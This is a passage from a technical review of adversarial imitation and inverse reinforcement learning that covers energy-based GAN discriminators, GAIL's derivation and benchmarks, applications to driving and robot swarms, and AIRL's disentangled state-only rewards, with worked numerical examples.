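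Kim and Bengio wanted a discriminator that would remain useful after training. They warned that a GAN's discriminator may lose much of what it learned as the generator improves, whereas an energy function could still compare any two images.

Calling the discriminator an energy function is not enough to achieve this. In *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2016) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and took the reconstruction error as the energy. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of generated ones up to a set margin. They proved that at equilibrium the generator matches the data and the energy is the same constant wherever data occur, which makes it uninformative there. To use the energy function as a digit classifier, they had to avoid this outcome by gradually shrinking the margin to zero.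 With 100 labeled examples, adversarial training then cut the classifier's error from 1.36% to 1.04%.

*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator is the generator's only source of training signal. If the generator already matches the data but the discriminator still scores some samples as more realistic than others, the generator will shift toward those samples and stop matching the data. It can therefore keep matching the data only if all the scores are equal.

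Their remedy is to add a second signal that balances the first. If the generator also receives a reward for entropy, the optimal cost is −log p plus a constant wherever data occur. At the optimum of the three-trajectory example, the cost pulls the policy toward the first trajectory and entropy pulls it toward the others. The sum c + log q is −0.41 for all three, so the policy gains nothing by shifting probability among them. If the second signal instead penalizes the sum of squared probabilities, the optimal cost is −p plus a constant.

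Dai and colleagues also show that adding an entropy term to a standard GAN is not enough, because the optimal discriminator still depends only on the ratio p/q, which is constant when p and q match. Finn and colleagues' discriminator avoids this problem by keeping the cost separate from log q.

To test the theory, Dai and colleagues trained four models on two-dimensional data with a known distribution. They converted each finished discriminator into a probability distribution and measured its KL divergence from the true one. Two of the models used an entropy term, which the researchers had to approximate because the generator's density was unavailable.

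| Model | Four equal clusters | Two clusters, weighted 90:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.20 | 6.49 |
| Energy-based, no entropy term | 6.22 | 6.50 |
| Entropy from a variational bound | 0.72 | 2.99 |
| Entropy from nearest neighbors | 0.09 | 0.52 |

All four generators produced good samples, so sample quality did not show whether the discriminator had kept any information about the density. The approximation also mattered. On the uneven clusters, the variational version assigned lower energy to the rarer cluster, reversing the true order. The nearest-neighbor version relies on distances between samples, and Dai and colleagues expect it to perform poorly on high-dimensional data.

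A network with a flat output has not necessarily forgotten everything. Dai and colleagues trained simple digit classifiers on the last-layer features of the finished discriminators. The average error was 1.19% with the nearest-neighbor version and 1.26% with the ordinary GAN, compared with 3.41% with a random network. Although the GAN discriminator's output no longer ranked the images by likelihood, its features still held information about digit categories, so Kim and Bengio's worry about forgetting looks somewhat overstated.

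Finn and colleagues proposed trying their discriminator with generators whose density can be computed. Gao, Nijkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models*, did this for images with a flow model, which has a computable density because it transforms noise through invertible steps. They first trained the flow model by maximum likelihood, but the energy model could still easily distinguish its images from real ones. They then trained the two models together, using the same form of discriminator as Finn and colleagues. The flow model's images improved significantly, and on two-dimensional data the energy model estimated densities accurately with a much simpler network than the flow model needed.

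Gao and colleagues explain that an ordinary GAN's discriminator learns only how the data differ from the generator's samples, so it has nothing left to represent when the difference disappears. Subtracting log q forces the energy model to represent everything the generator has learned as well as the remaining difference.

GAIL also trains a policy whose density is available, but its discriminator doesn't use that density. Finn and colleagues conclude that GAIL's cost function stays implicit in the classifier and cannot be recovered, so users are left with only the policy.

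## GAIL: imitation without recovering a reward

Guided cost learning produces both a cost and a policy, and on the hardest tasks its designers recommended keeping only the policy. Ho and Ermon questioned whether imitation needs the cost at all if the goal is good behavior. Researchers often evaluate IRL algorithms by how well an agent behaves when it optimizes the learned cost, but learning that cost can take a lot of computation and still doesn't tell the agent how to act. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy IRL followed by reinforcement learning would produce, and then designed GAIL to train such a policy directly.

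### What IRL followed by reinforcement learning computes

The derivation starts from maximum causal entropy IRL and adds a regularizer, ψ(c), a convex function that penalizes some costs more than others. Without a penalty, a very flexible cost function would overfit a small set of demonstrations. IRL chooses the cost c that maximizes

−ψ(c) + min_π ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_E[c].

Here E_π[c] is the policy's expected discounted cost, E_E[c] is the expert's, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The expression is large when the expert's cost is low and every other policy's cost is high. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimizes E_π[c] − H(π) for the chosen cost.

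Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together produce the policy that minimizes

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. The function ψ*, called the convex conjugate of ψ, is

ψ*(x) = max_c ( Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c) ).

It measures the difference between the two occupancy measures using the cost function that maximizes this difference minus the function's penalty. The minimization over policies no longer involves any particular learned cost function.

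The proof first replaces policies with occupancy measures. A policy's expected cost is Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a), which is linear in ρ. Each policy has exactly one occupancy measure, and dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s gives back the policy. A valid occupancy measure is nonnegative, and its visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the arrivals from preceding state-action pairs. These constraints are linear, so the valid measures form a convex set. Entropy is strictly concave on that set.

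Both stages now operate on one function:

L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c.

IRL finds the c that maximizes the minimum of L over ρ, and reinforcement learning finds the ρ that attains this minimum. Because L is convex in ρ and concave in c, maximizing over c for each ρ and then minimizing over ρ gives the same value, and the solutions meet at a saddle point. Maximizing over c turns all the terms containing c into ψ*(ρ − ρ_E), which gives the result. The entropy is strictly concave, so the optimal ρ is unique and both orders of optimization lead to the same policy.

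### A constant regularizer gives exact matching

If ψ is constant, any mismatch between ρ_π and ρ_E makes ψ* infinite, because the maximizing cost can grow without limit wherever the two differ. The policy must therefore maximize entropy while matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly, with ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state-action pair. The cost of each pair is the Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, of its constraint.

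Suppose a driver makes only one decision, at junction C, and takes the bridge on 80% of days and the tunnel on 20%. The multipliers are −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the bridge and −log 0.2 = 1.61 for the tunnel, up to a shared constant. An agent that minimizes expected cost minus entropy, with these multipliers as the costs, also takes the bridge 80% of the time. Ho and Ermon therefore describe IRL as a procedure for inducing a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure. Classic algorithms such as that of Ziebart and colleagues use dual ascent, which adjusts the multipliers and solves the whole control problem again after each adjustment.

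A reviewer for the NIPS conference asked what conditions the duality argument needs, and Ho and Ermon's published version adds that the expert must visit every state-action pair with positive frequency. If the driver never took the tunnel, the tunnel's multiplier would be −log 0, which is infinite. The proof also covers only finite sets of states and actions, although most of the paper's experiments use continuous ones.

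Exact matching has little practical use in a large environment. If the demonstrations contain only a few thousand state-action pairs, almost every possible pair has an estimated frequency of zero, and the policy would have to avoid those pairs just because they are missing from the data.

### Linear costs give apprenticeship learning

ψ can also be zero for costs in some class and infinite for all others. The policy then minimizes its largest excess cost over the expert across that class, minus its entropy. This is an entropy-regularized form of apprenticeship learning, an older approach in which the costs are weighted sums of hand-chosen features.

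The rule for the weights determines the algorithm. Abbeel and Ng limited the length of the weight vector to 1, which makes the worst excess cost equal to the distance between the policy's average features and the expert's. Syed and colleagues used nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which makes the worst excess cost equal to the largest excess on any single feature.

Both versions can fail to imitate the expert if the features leave something out. Suppose travel time is the only feature in the example town. An expert who always takes the direct road and an agent that always takes the bridge both need four minutes, so their features match. This doesn't matter if the expert cares only about time, but if the expert is avoiding a toll on the bridge, no cost in the class can express that.

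The restriction makes computation easier. An earlier algorithm by Ho, Gupta and Ermon used simple formulas to fit linear costs and trained neural-network policies on them, in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions. GAIL keeps that algorithm's structure but replaces the linear cost with a discriminator.

### The GAIL regularizer gives Jensen–Shannon divergence

GAIL's regularizer allows any cost that is negative everywhere. Its penalty is the average over the expert's state-action pairs of

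g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c).

The penalty is smallest at a cost of −0.69. It rises without limit as the cost of the expert's behavior approaches zero, and roughly linearly as that cost becomes more negative. The penalty is an average over demonstrations, so it adapts to each dataset.

Putting this penalty into the formula for ψ* cancels the expert's linear cost term and leaves

max_c Σ [ ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c) ].

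Now write the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. The sum becomes

ρ_π log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D,

which is the GAN discriminator's objective applied to state-action pairs. As in a GAN, its maximum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence up to a constant shift and scaling, once both occupancy measures are normalized to sum to 1, so GAIL can in principle imitate the expert exactly. The divergence also gives a finite penalty for a partial mismatch, which exact matching does not. Other classification losses give other divergences.

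### The algorithm

Ho and Ermon label the agent's samples 1 and the expert's 0, so their discriminator's output is 1 − D in the convention used here. After swapping the labels, each round of GAIL has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that increases the average of log D over expert pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the agent's pairs.
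3. Use log(1 − D) as the cost, add up the discounted cost that follows each action, and make actions with low totals more likely.

In reward terms, the agent receives −log(1 − D), which is always positive and can therefore favor longer episodes. Because the third step adds up future costs, it also penalizes actions that lead to unfamiliar states later, which behavioral cloning does not do.

For the third step, GAIL uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which estimates the policy gradient from samples and limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the sampled states. The gradient estimates are noisy, and without the limit one bad estimate could ruin the policy. The objective also includes an entropy bonus with weight λ, but Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except one, so on the others the objective was only to match occupancy measures.

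One reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper felt that it glossed over how hard GANs are to train. The reviewer also suspected that unbounded rewards would make the gradient estimates very noisy, and asked what measures had kept training stable.

### One update at the junction

Suppose again that the expert takes the bridge 80% of the time, and that the agent starts by choosing the bridge and tunnel equally often. For simplicity, assume the discriminator reaches its optimum in each round. D is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, for the bridge and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, for the tunnel.

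The rewards are 0.96 for the bridge and 0.34 for the tunnel. Their average under the current policy is 0.65, so the bridge has an advantage of 0.31 and the tunnel of −0.31. The policy update makes the bridge more likely. If TRPO limits the KL divergence to 0.01, the bridge's probability can rise from 50% to about 57% in one step.

| Agent's use of the bridge | D, bridge | D, tunnel | Reward, bridge | Reward, tunnel |
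|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 57% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The difference between the rewards shrinks from 0.62 to 0.49 after one update and reaches zero when the agent matches the expert. If the discriminator stopped learning after the first round, the bridge would always have the higher reward, and an agent trained without an entropy bonus would end up taking it every day. The agent learns to take the tunnel on 20% of its trips, as the expert does, only because the reward keeps changing.

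Guided cost learning and GAIL alternate between the same two kinds of update, as Ho and Ermon remark, despite their completely different derivations. But guided cost learning is equivalent to training a discriminator that contains the policy's density, and its optimal costs at this junction differ by log 4, or 1.39, whatever the agent does. GAIL's discriminator has no separate term for the policy, so its output depends on both the expert's frequencies and the agent's.

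### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three were small, classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move to a target, and in the other five, a body such as a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to move forward.

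The experts were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true cost. Each demonstration trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. The datasets had 1 to 10 trajectories for the classic tasks, 4 to 18 for Reacher, 80 to 240 for the humanoid, and 4 to 25 for the others. The baselines were behavioral cloning and the two kinds of apprenticeship learning. Every method trained a policy network of the same size.

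These are the average scores with the smallest datasets for the five movement tasks, plus the largest dataset for the humanoid:

| Task | Trajectories | Expert | Cloning | Feature-distance matching | Worst-feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
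| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the MuJoCo tasks other than Reacher. It matched the expert on the humanoid with every dataset, while behavioral cloning stayed below 0.6. Both apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions on the ant, which suggests that their linear cost functions could not describe its gait. GAIL's advantage on the classic tasks was smaller than the paper's text implies. Feature-distance matching scored slightly higher on Mountain Car with three of the four dataset sizes, although Ho and Ermon write that GAIL consistently beat all the baselines on the classic tasks.

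Reacher was the exception. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11, close to the expert's −4, while GAIL scored −67, worse than a random policy's −43. An entropy bonus with λ = 0.001 improved GAIL's score to −32. With 11 trajectories, GAIL and cloning were about equal, and with 18, cloning was slightly ahead.

The published version reports five to seven training runs for every task except the humanoid, which Ho and Ermon did not repeat because they lacked time. The humanoid result, the paper's most impressive, therefore has no measure of variation between runs.

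### Was cloning a fair baseline?

Cloning's scores were erratic. On Walker, they fell from 5,947 with 11 trajectories to 1,264 with 18. More demonstrations should not make a well-trained policy so much worse, so some of the gap between cloning and GAIL may come from how Ho and Ermon trained the cloned policies.

Later experiments support this suspicion. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which introduced a rival method called ValueDICE, used Ho and Ermon's expert demonstrations and found that cloning usually failed with one trajectory but matched the expert's performance with ten. Li, Xu and Yu (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, found that cloning nearly matched the expert even with little data if they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the benchmarks in Ho and Ermon's paper as easy.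 Ordinary cloning solves them if the policy class can represent the expert, so they do not really test compounding errors.

These results are not direct replications, because the amount of data in a trajectory varies. Ten complete trajectories can contain far more information than ten sets of 50 state-action pairs. Li and colleagues also found that ValueDICE works with complete expert trajectories but not with trajectories that include only some of the steps. GAIL may well have an advantage when demonstrations are very sparse, but the original experiments probably make cloning look worse than it generally is.

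### The price in practice runs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training used 1.5 million state-action pairs for the classic tasks, 10 million for Reacher, 25 million for most of the others and 75 million for the humanoid (training rounds multiplied by pairs collected per round). The smallest humanoid demonstration dataset had only about 4,000 pairs.

GAIL needs an amount of interaction with the environment comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts on the true cost. One reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper called this its major limitation and asked for more emphasis on it. Guided cost learning needs far fewer trials, but it depends on locally linear models of the dynamics, which GAIL does not use.

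Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to train considerably faster when started from a cloned policy. However, behavioral cloning did not work as a pre-training step for GAIL in the experiments reported in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020). The paper instead combines cloning with GAIL during training to reduce interaction with the environment.

### Human driving

Simulated traffic for testing autonomous cars needs realistic human drivers. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) trained a driving policy with GAIL on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a 640-meter stretch of a Los Angeles highway. The policy received information about the car's motion, the lane and the car ahead, along with readings from 20 simulated distance sensors, and it controlled acceleration and turning.

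Cloned policies predicted the next few moments about as well as GAIL, but their errors accumulated. Among the learned policies, GAIL's had the fewest collisions and stayed on the road much longer than the others. A hand-written driving model that should never crash collided about as often as the better GAIL policy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest this was because the recorded cars around it could not fully react.

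The policy's performance fell quickly when it controlled many cars at once. In training, it had driven a single car among recorded human drivers, but now the cars around it were also making the policy's mistakes. Training a shared policy on a growing number of cars, up to 100, made the decline much more gradual.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also added hand-written penalties for collisions, leaving the road and braking hard. All three became less common, and the simulated cars followed the recorded trajectories more closely. The discriminator alone was evidently not enough to teach these rules. But the penalties may also have helped by keeping exploration away from bad states, so their success doesn't show that the discriminator had learned nothing about safety.

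GAIL also had trouble maintaining distinct driving styles. On a simulated oval track with aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating drivers, it preserved their differences for about ten seconds and then drifted toward an average driver. A version that inferred each driver's style from a short recording before taking over kept the styles distinct for longer.

At Waymo, an autonomous car company, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to dense city driving in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, using expert data from over 100,000 miles in San Francisco. In their simulator, each action is the change in the car's position and other state variables, so gradients can pass from the discriminator back through the car's motion to earlier decisions. This avoids the noisy gradient estimates that GAIL needs when the dynamics are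 unknown. Combining the adversarial loss with a cloning loss worked better than cloning alone, and the best policy approached the expert's overall performance. The simulated car could also follow routes that the expert had not taken, but a separate planner supplied each route, so the car did not have to infer a destination from the demonstrations.

### Robot swarms

In a swarm, the desired behavior is defined for the group, but each robot acts on what it can sense nearby. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) trained one policy to control three wheeled robots. The discriminator received group measurements, such as average speed and distance from the swarm's center, together with an action. Human operators gave 51-second demonstrations in a simulator by issuing commands such as "come" or "stop". For comparison, Kraus and Kuckling also used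 demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward.

The results varied widely across six missions. The robots learned to stand still as well as their demonstrators did. When the goal was to move as fast as possible, they scored higher than the human demonstrations, in which robots stopped to turn whenever they met a wall. The learned policy steered around obstacles without stopping, and Kraus and Kuckling say that this failure to copy the turns needs further investigation.

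In the gathering mission, policies trained on human demonstrations mostly stayed where they were and approached each other slowly. The operators had quickly brought the robots together, then left them motionless for the rest of the recording. An occupancy measure counts how often each situation occurs, so the long wait outweighed the short movement that achieved the goal. Demonstrations in which the group kept moving led to better imitation. In the spreading-out mission, GAIL did only slightly better than untrained policies, partly because the robots could not detect neighbors more than two meters away.

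Two missions failed. In one, robots that should have moved at a constant 0.1 meters per second alternated between stopping and moving, and scored worse than before training. Kraus and Kuckling could not explain this. In the other, a foraging mission, the robots had to travel between two colored areas but learned only to wander faster. Visits to the areas were so much more frequent in the human demonstrations that the discriminator could easily identify the agent's behavior. Kraus and Kuckling think this made the reward flat, because no small improvement in the policy could change the classification.

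They also tested the policies for the other five missions on physical robots. The behaviors were still recognizable, but a safety layer that stopped robots before collisions changed the scores. Performance fell in the gathering and full-speed missions, while in the constant-speed mission the robots came closer to the target speed than they had in simulation.

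## AIRL: separating the reward from the environment's dynamics

A GAIL policy fits only the environment it was trained in, and GAIL's discriminator gives the same output for every input once the agent matches the expert. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that a new agent could optimize after the environment had changed. They started from the discriminator of Finn and colleagues, which separates a learned cost from the policy's density. They changed it to classify single steps instead of whole trajectories, and split the learned function into a reward and a shaping term.

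### From trajectories to single steps

Fu and colleagues blame the poor performance of GAN-GCL, the trajectory-level algorithm, on the high variance of estimates over whole trajectories. Small differences add up over a long trajectory. If the agent's log-probability for the expert's action is too low by 0.1 at each of 200 steps, its probability for the whole trajectory is too low by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. The classifier's output is then very close to 0 or 1 and gives the agent little to learn from. A trajectory-level classifier also has fewer expert examples to train on. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each provide only 50 examples for it, compared with 50,000 for a classifier of individual steps.

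Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, therefore uses

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a learned function, and the program reads π(a|s) off the current policy. As in the trajectory-level version, the log-odds are the learned function minus the policy's log-probability:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The agent receives this quantity as its reward, so it again maximizes the learned function plus the policy's entropy.

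When the agent matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. This requires exp(f) to equal π, which is now the expert's policy π_E, so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

In the maximum-entropy model, this logarithm, log π_E, equals the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Here Q(s,a) is the reward for an action plus the discounted reward and entropy that follow it, and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over the actions. The equality holds because the expert chooses each action with probability exp(Q − V). At junction C in the example town, Q is −3 for the bridge and −4 for the tunnel, which makes V about −2.69. The advantages are therefore −0.31 and −1.31, and the driver takes the bridge 73% of the time.

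Until the agent matches the expert, f also depends on how often the agent visits each state. The classifier compares how often the expert and the agent produce each state-action pair, but the formula for D accounts only for the agent's choice of action. The best f therefore includes an extra term, the log of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the agent's in that state. If the agent reaches C half as often as the expert, f is higher by log 2 for every action there. Finn and colleagues' trajectory-level cost has no such term at its optimum, so the single-step version depends more on the policy until training converges.

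### Why the advantage makes a poor reward

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that connects IRL with economics, describes log π as a trivial estimate of the reward. It fits the observed behavior perfectly, and anyone with a cloned policy can compute it. It is also a shaped version of the true reward, with V as the potential:

log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

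A new agent that optimizes this reward learns nothing about the expert's goal. At each state, the values of exp(f) are the expert's action probabilities, which add up to 1, so the soft value of every state under f is log 1, or zero, whatever the dynamics are. Since every next state has the same value, an agent trained on f with an entropy bonus chooses each action as often as the expert did in the original environment. Fu and colleagues observed much the same in their experiments, where this reward only encouraged the agent to mimic the expert, even after the environment changed.

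A corridor of three rooms, adapted from one of their proofs, shows the failure. The agent starts in the middle room, which has a red button and a blue one. Red moves it to the left room and blue to the right. In either end room, the only action is to return to the middle. The reward is 1 for leaving the left room, −1 for leaving the right room, and 0 for leaving the middle room. With γ = 1, the best policy is to press red every time, which yields a reward of 1 per round trip.

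Now shape the reward with a potential of 1 in the left room, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right room.

| Room and action | Next room in training | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, red | Left | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Middle, blue | Right | 0 | 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 |
| Left, return | Middle | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Right, return | Middle | −1 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 |

Both rewards give 1 for a round trip to the left and −1 for a round trip to the right, so both make red the best choice. Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that red leads to the right room and blue to the left. Under the true reward, the agent should switch to blue. The shaped reward still gives 1 for pressing red in the middle room, so an agent trained on it keeps pressing red. After ten round trips, its total is 10 under the shaped reward and −10 under the true reward.

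The shaped reward fails because it depends on the state and the action, so it encodes where each button used to lead. A shaped reward that depends on the next room would give 1 for any move from the middle room to the left room, and would still work after the swap. Gleave and Toyer prove that this form of shaping preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics, including for entropy-regularized agents. But demonstrations constrain a learned function only on transitions that can occur in training. Pressing red never led to the right room during training, so a network's output for that transition could be anything.

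### Disentangled rewards and linked states

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The shaped reward in the corridor is disentangled with respect to the original wiring alone, but not both wirings together.

They address this by letting the learned reward depend only on the current state. Theorem 5.1 in their paper gives the conditions under which this works. If the true reward depends only on the state, IRL finds a state-only reward that produces the optimal policy in training, and the training dynamics satisfy a "decomposability condition", then the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

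The dynamics are decomposable if every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The corridor does not satisfy this condition. The two ends are linked because the middle room leads to both, but no room leads both to the middle and to an end, so even a state-only reward is ambiguous. Adding 5 to the reward in the middle room and subtracting 5 at both ends gives −4 on the left, 5 in the middle and −6 on the right. A round trip to the left still earns 1 and a round trip to the right still earns −1, so the new reward explains the expert's behavior and would still work if the wires were swapped. But it fails if the agent moves to a corridor where it can stay in any room. Under the true reward the agent should stay on the left and earn 1 per step, but under the learned reward it would stay in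 the middle, where the true reward is 0.

A "stay" button in the middle room during training would have prevented this mistake. The expert would not have pressed it, which contradicts a reward of 5 for staying there. The button would also let the middle room lead to itself and both ends, linking all three rooms.

The proof generalizes this example. If two state-only rewards r and r′ produce the same policy under deterministic dynamics, they can differ only by shaping:

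r′(s) − r(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. Φ must therefore have the same value at every state that can follow s. This equality carries over from state to state through links, so if all states are linked, Φ is constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy as long as the agent cannot change the length of an episode.

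Gleave and Toyer point out that the condition is easy to violate. For example, if every action on a grid moves the agent to a neighboring square, and the squares are colored like a checkerboard, only squares of the same color are linked. Adding an action that leaves the agent in place links all the squares. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard MuJoCo tasks or Atari games do. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some dynamics satisfy the condition but still do not allow AIRL to recover the reward.

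Conversely, by Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. The corridor with swapped buttons comes from the theorem's proof. Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state. This is too broad, because shaping that depends on the next state is safe under all dynamics, but the theorem holds for rewards that depend on the state and action.

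Restricting the reward can remove the ambiguity, and so can demonstrations from two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL needs demonstrations from only one environment but requires stronger assumptions about the reward.

### Splitting the discriminator's function

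A state-only function cannot simply replace f in the discriminator. At the optimum f has to equal the advantage, which differs between actions in the same state. Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward that users keep after training. The function h is a potential that lets the discriminator represent shaping that would otherwise end up in g.

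Under deterministic dynamics and a state-only true reward, the expert's advantage has the same form: r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). If training reaches the optimum, the two expressions are equal for every possible step. Moving the terms for the current state to one side gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side does not depend on the agent's next action, so V − h must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If all states are linked, V − h is the same everywhere, so h equals the expert's value function plus a constant, and g equals the true reward plus a constant.

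To see what the split achieves, suppose the corridor's middle room also has a stay button, γ is 0.5, and the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. The soft values are then 1.89 on the left, 1.79 in the middle and −0.11 on the right. In the middle room, the expert presses red 43% of the time, stay 41% and blue 16%.

| Room and action | True reward, r(s) | Shaping, γV(s′) − V(s) | Advantage, f |
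|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, red | 0 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Middle, stay | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Middle, blue | 0 | −1.84 | −1.84 |
| Left, return | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Right, return | −1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The advantage is zero in both end rooms because the agent has no choice there, even though the true rewards differ by 2. That difference remains only as a gap of 1 between the red and blue buttons. If someone swaps the wires, an agent trained on f still presses red most often, which now takes it to the right room. An agent trained on g receives 1 in the left room and −1 in the right room, up to a constant, and learns to press blue.

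The town does not meet the assumptions because the driver's costs depend on the roads, which are actions. The bridge and the tunnel both lead from C to B, so g(C) + γh(B) − h(C) is the same for both, and this discriminator cannot represent the driver's preference for the bridge. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that economic applications rarely satisfy the assumptions either, because people's payoffs usually depend on their actions.

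Random dynamics cause a similar problem. Two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities. Gleave and Toyer point out that the actions can then have different advantages, while a function of only the current and next states gives both the same score. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage in such environments. The result also depends on finding a global optimum, which AIRL cannot guarantee.

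### The algorithm

Each round of AIRL has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression, so that D separates the expert's steps from the agent's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, for each of the agent's steps.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

After the last round, users can train a new agent on g alone. The open-source Python library imitation makes the same separation. Its documentation page, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, lists one reward for training the policy and an unshaped one for testing. The library also requires a stochastic expert, probably because the ideal f is log π_E, which is minus infinity for any action the expert never takes.

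The theory covers only the end of training. Fu and colleagues found that, during training, IRL methods commonly learn a reward that explains behavior only near the current policy. The discriminator may stop penalizing an earlier policy's mistakes, so a new agent starting from scratch can repeat them without losing reward. The cost function for pouring almonds in guided cost learning had a similar weakness. To reduce the problem, Fu and colleagues trained each discriminator on agent samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

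In the continuous control tasks, g was a linear function and h was a two-layer network. A linear g suited tasks that consist of moving forward, because a reward for forward speed is linear if speed is one of the inputs. It also limited how complicated g's errors could be, which may partly explain g's success in transfer.

Some later papers drop the state-only form because it requires the next state. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), which adds supervised guidance from expert data, uses the state-action form instead, on the grounds that the next state is often unavailable when the learner has only recorded data or sees only part of the environment.

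### Random problems with 16 states

In their first experiment, Fu and colleagues used small problems where they could compare the learned reward directly with the true one. Each had 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and the agent always started in state 1.

State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, whereas the state-action version recovered a shaped advantage. The researchers then drew new transition probabilities and trained new agents on the frozen rewards. Agents trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, but those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

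These results support the theory well, but the conditions favored the method. The true reward depended only on the state, and the problems were small enough to store g and h as tables and compute optimal policies by dynamic programming. Randomly drawn transition probabilities would normally make the dynamics random, so the method probably also worked somewhat beyond the deterministic case that the recovery proof covers.

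### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Two harder experiments tested transfer in continuous control. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, it had to go around the left side of a wall. For the test, the researchers moved the wall so that the point had to go around the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run forward. For the test, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs.

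In both experiments, Fu and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed environment. For GAIL, they transferred the trained policy without further training. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
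| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, transferred policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

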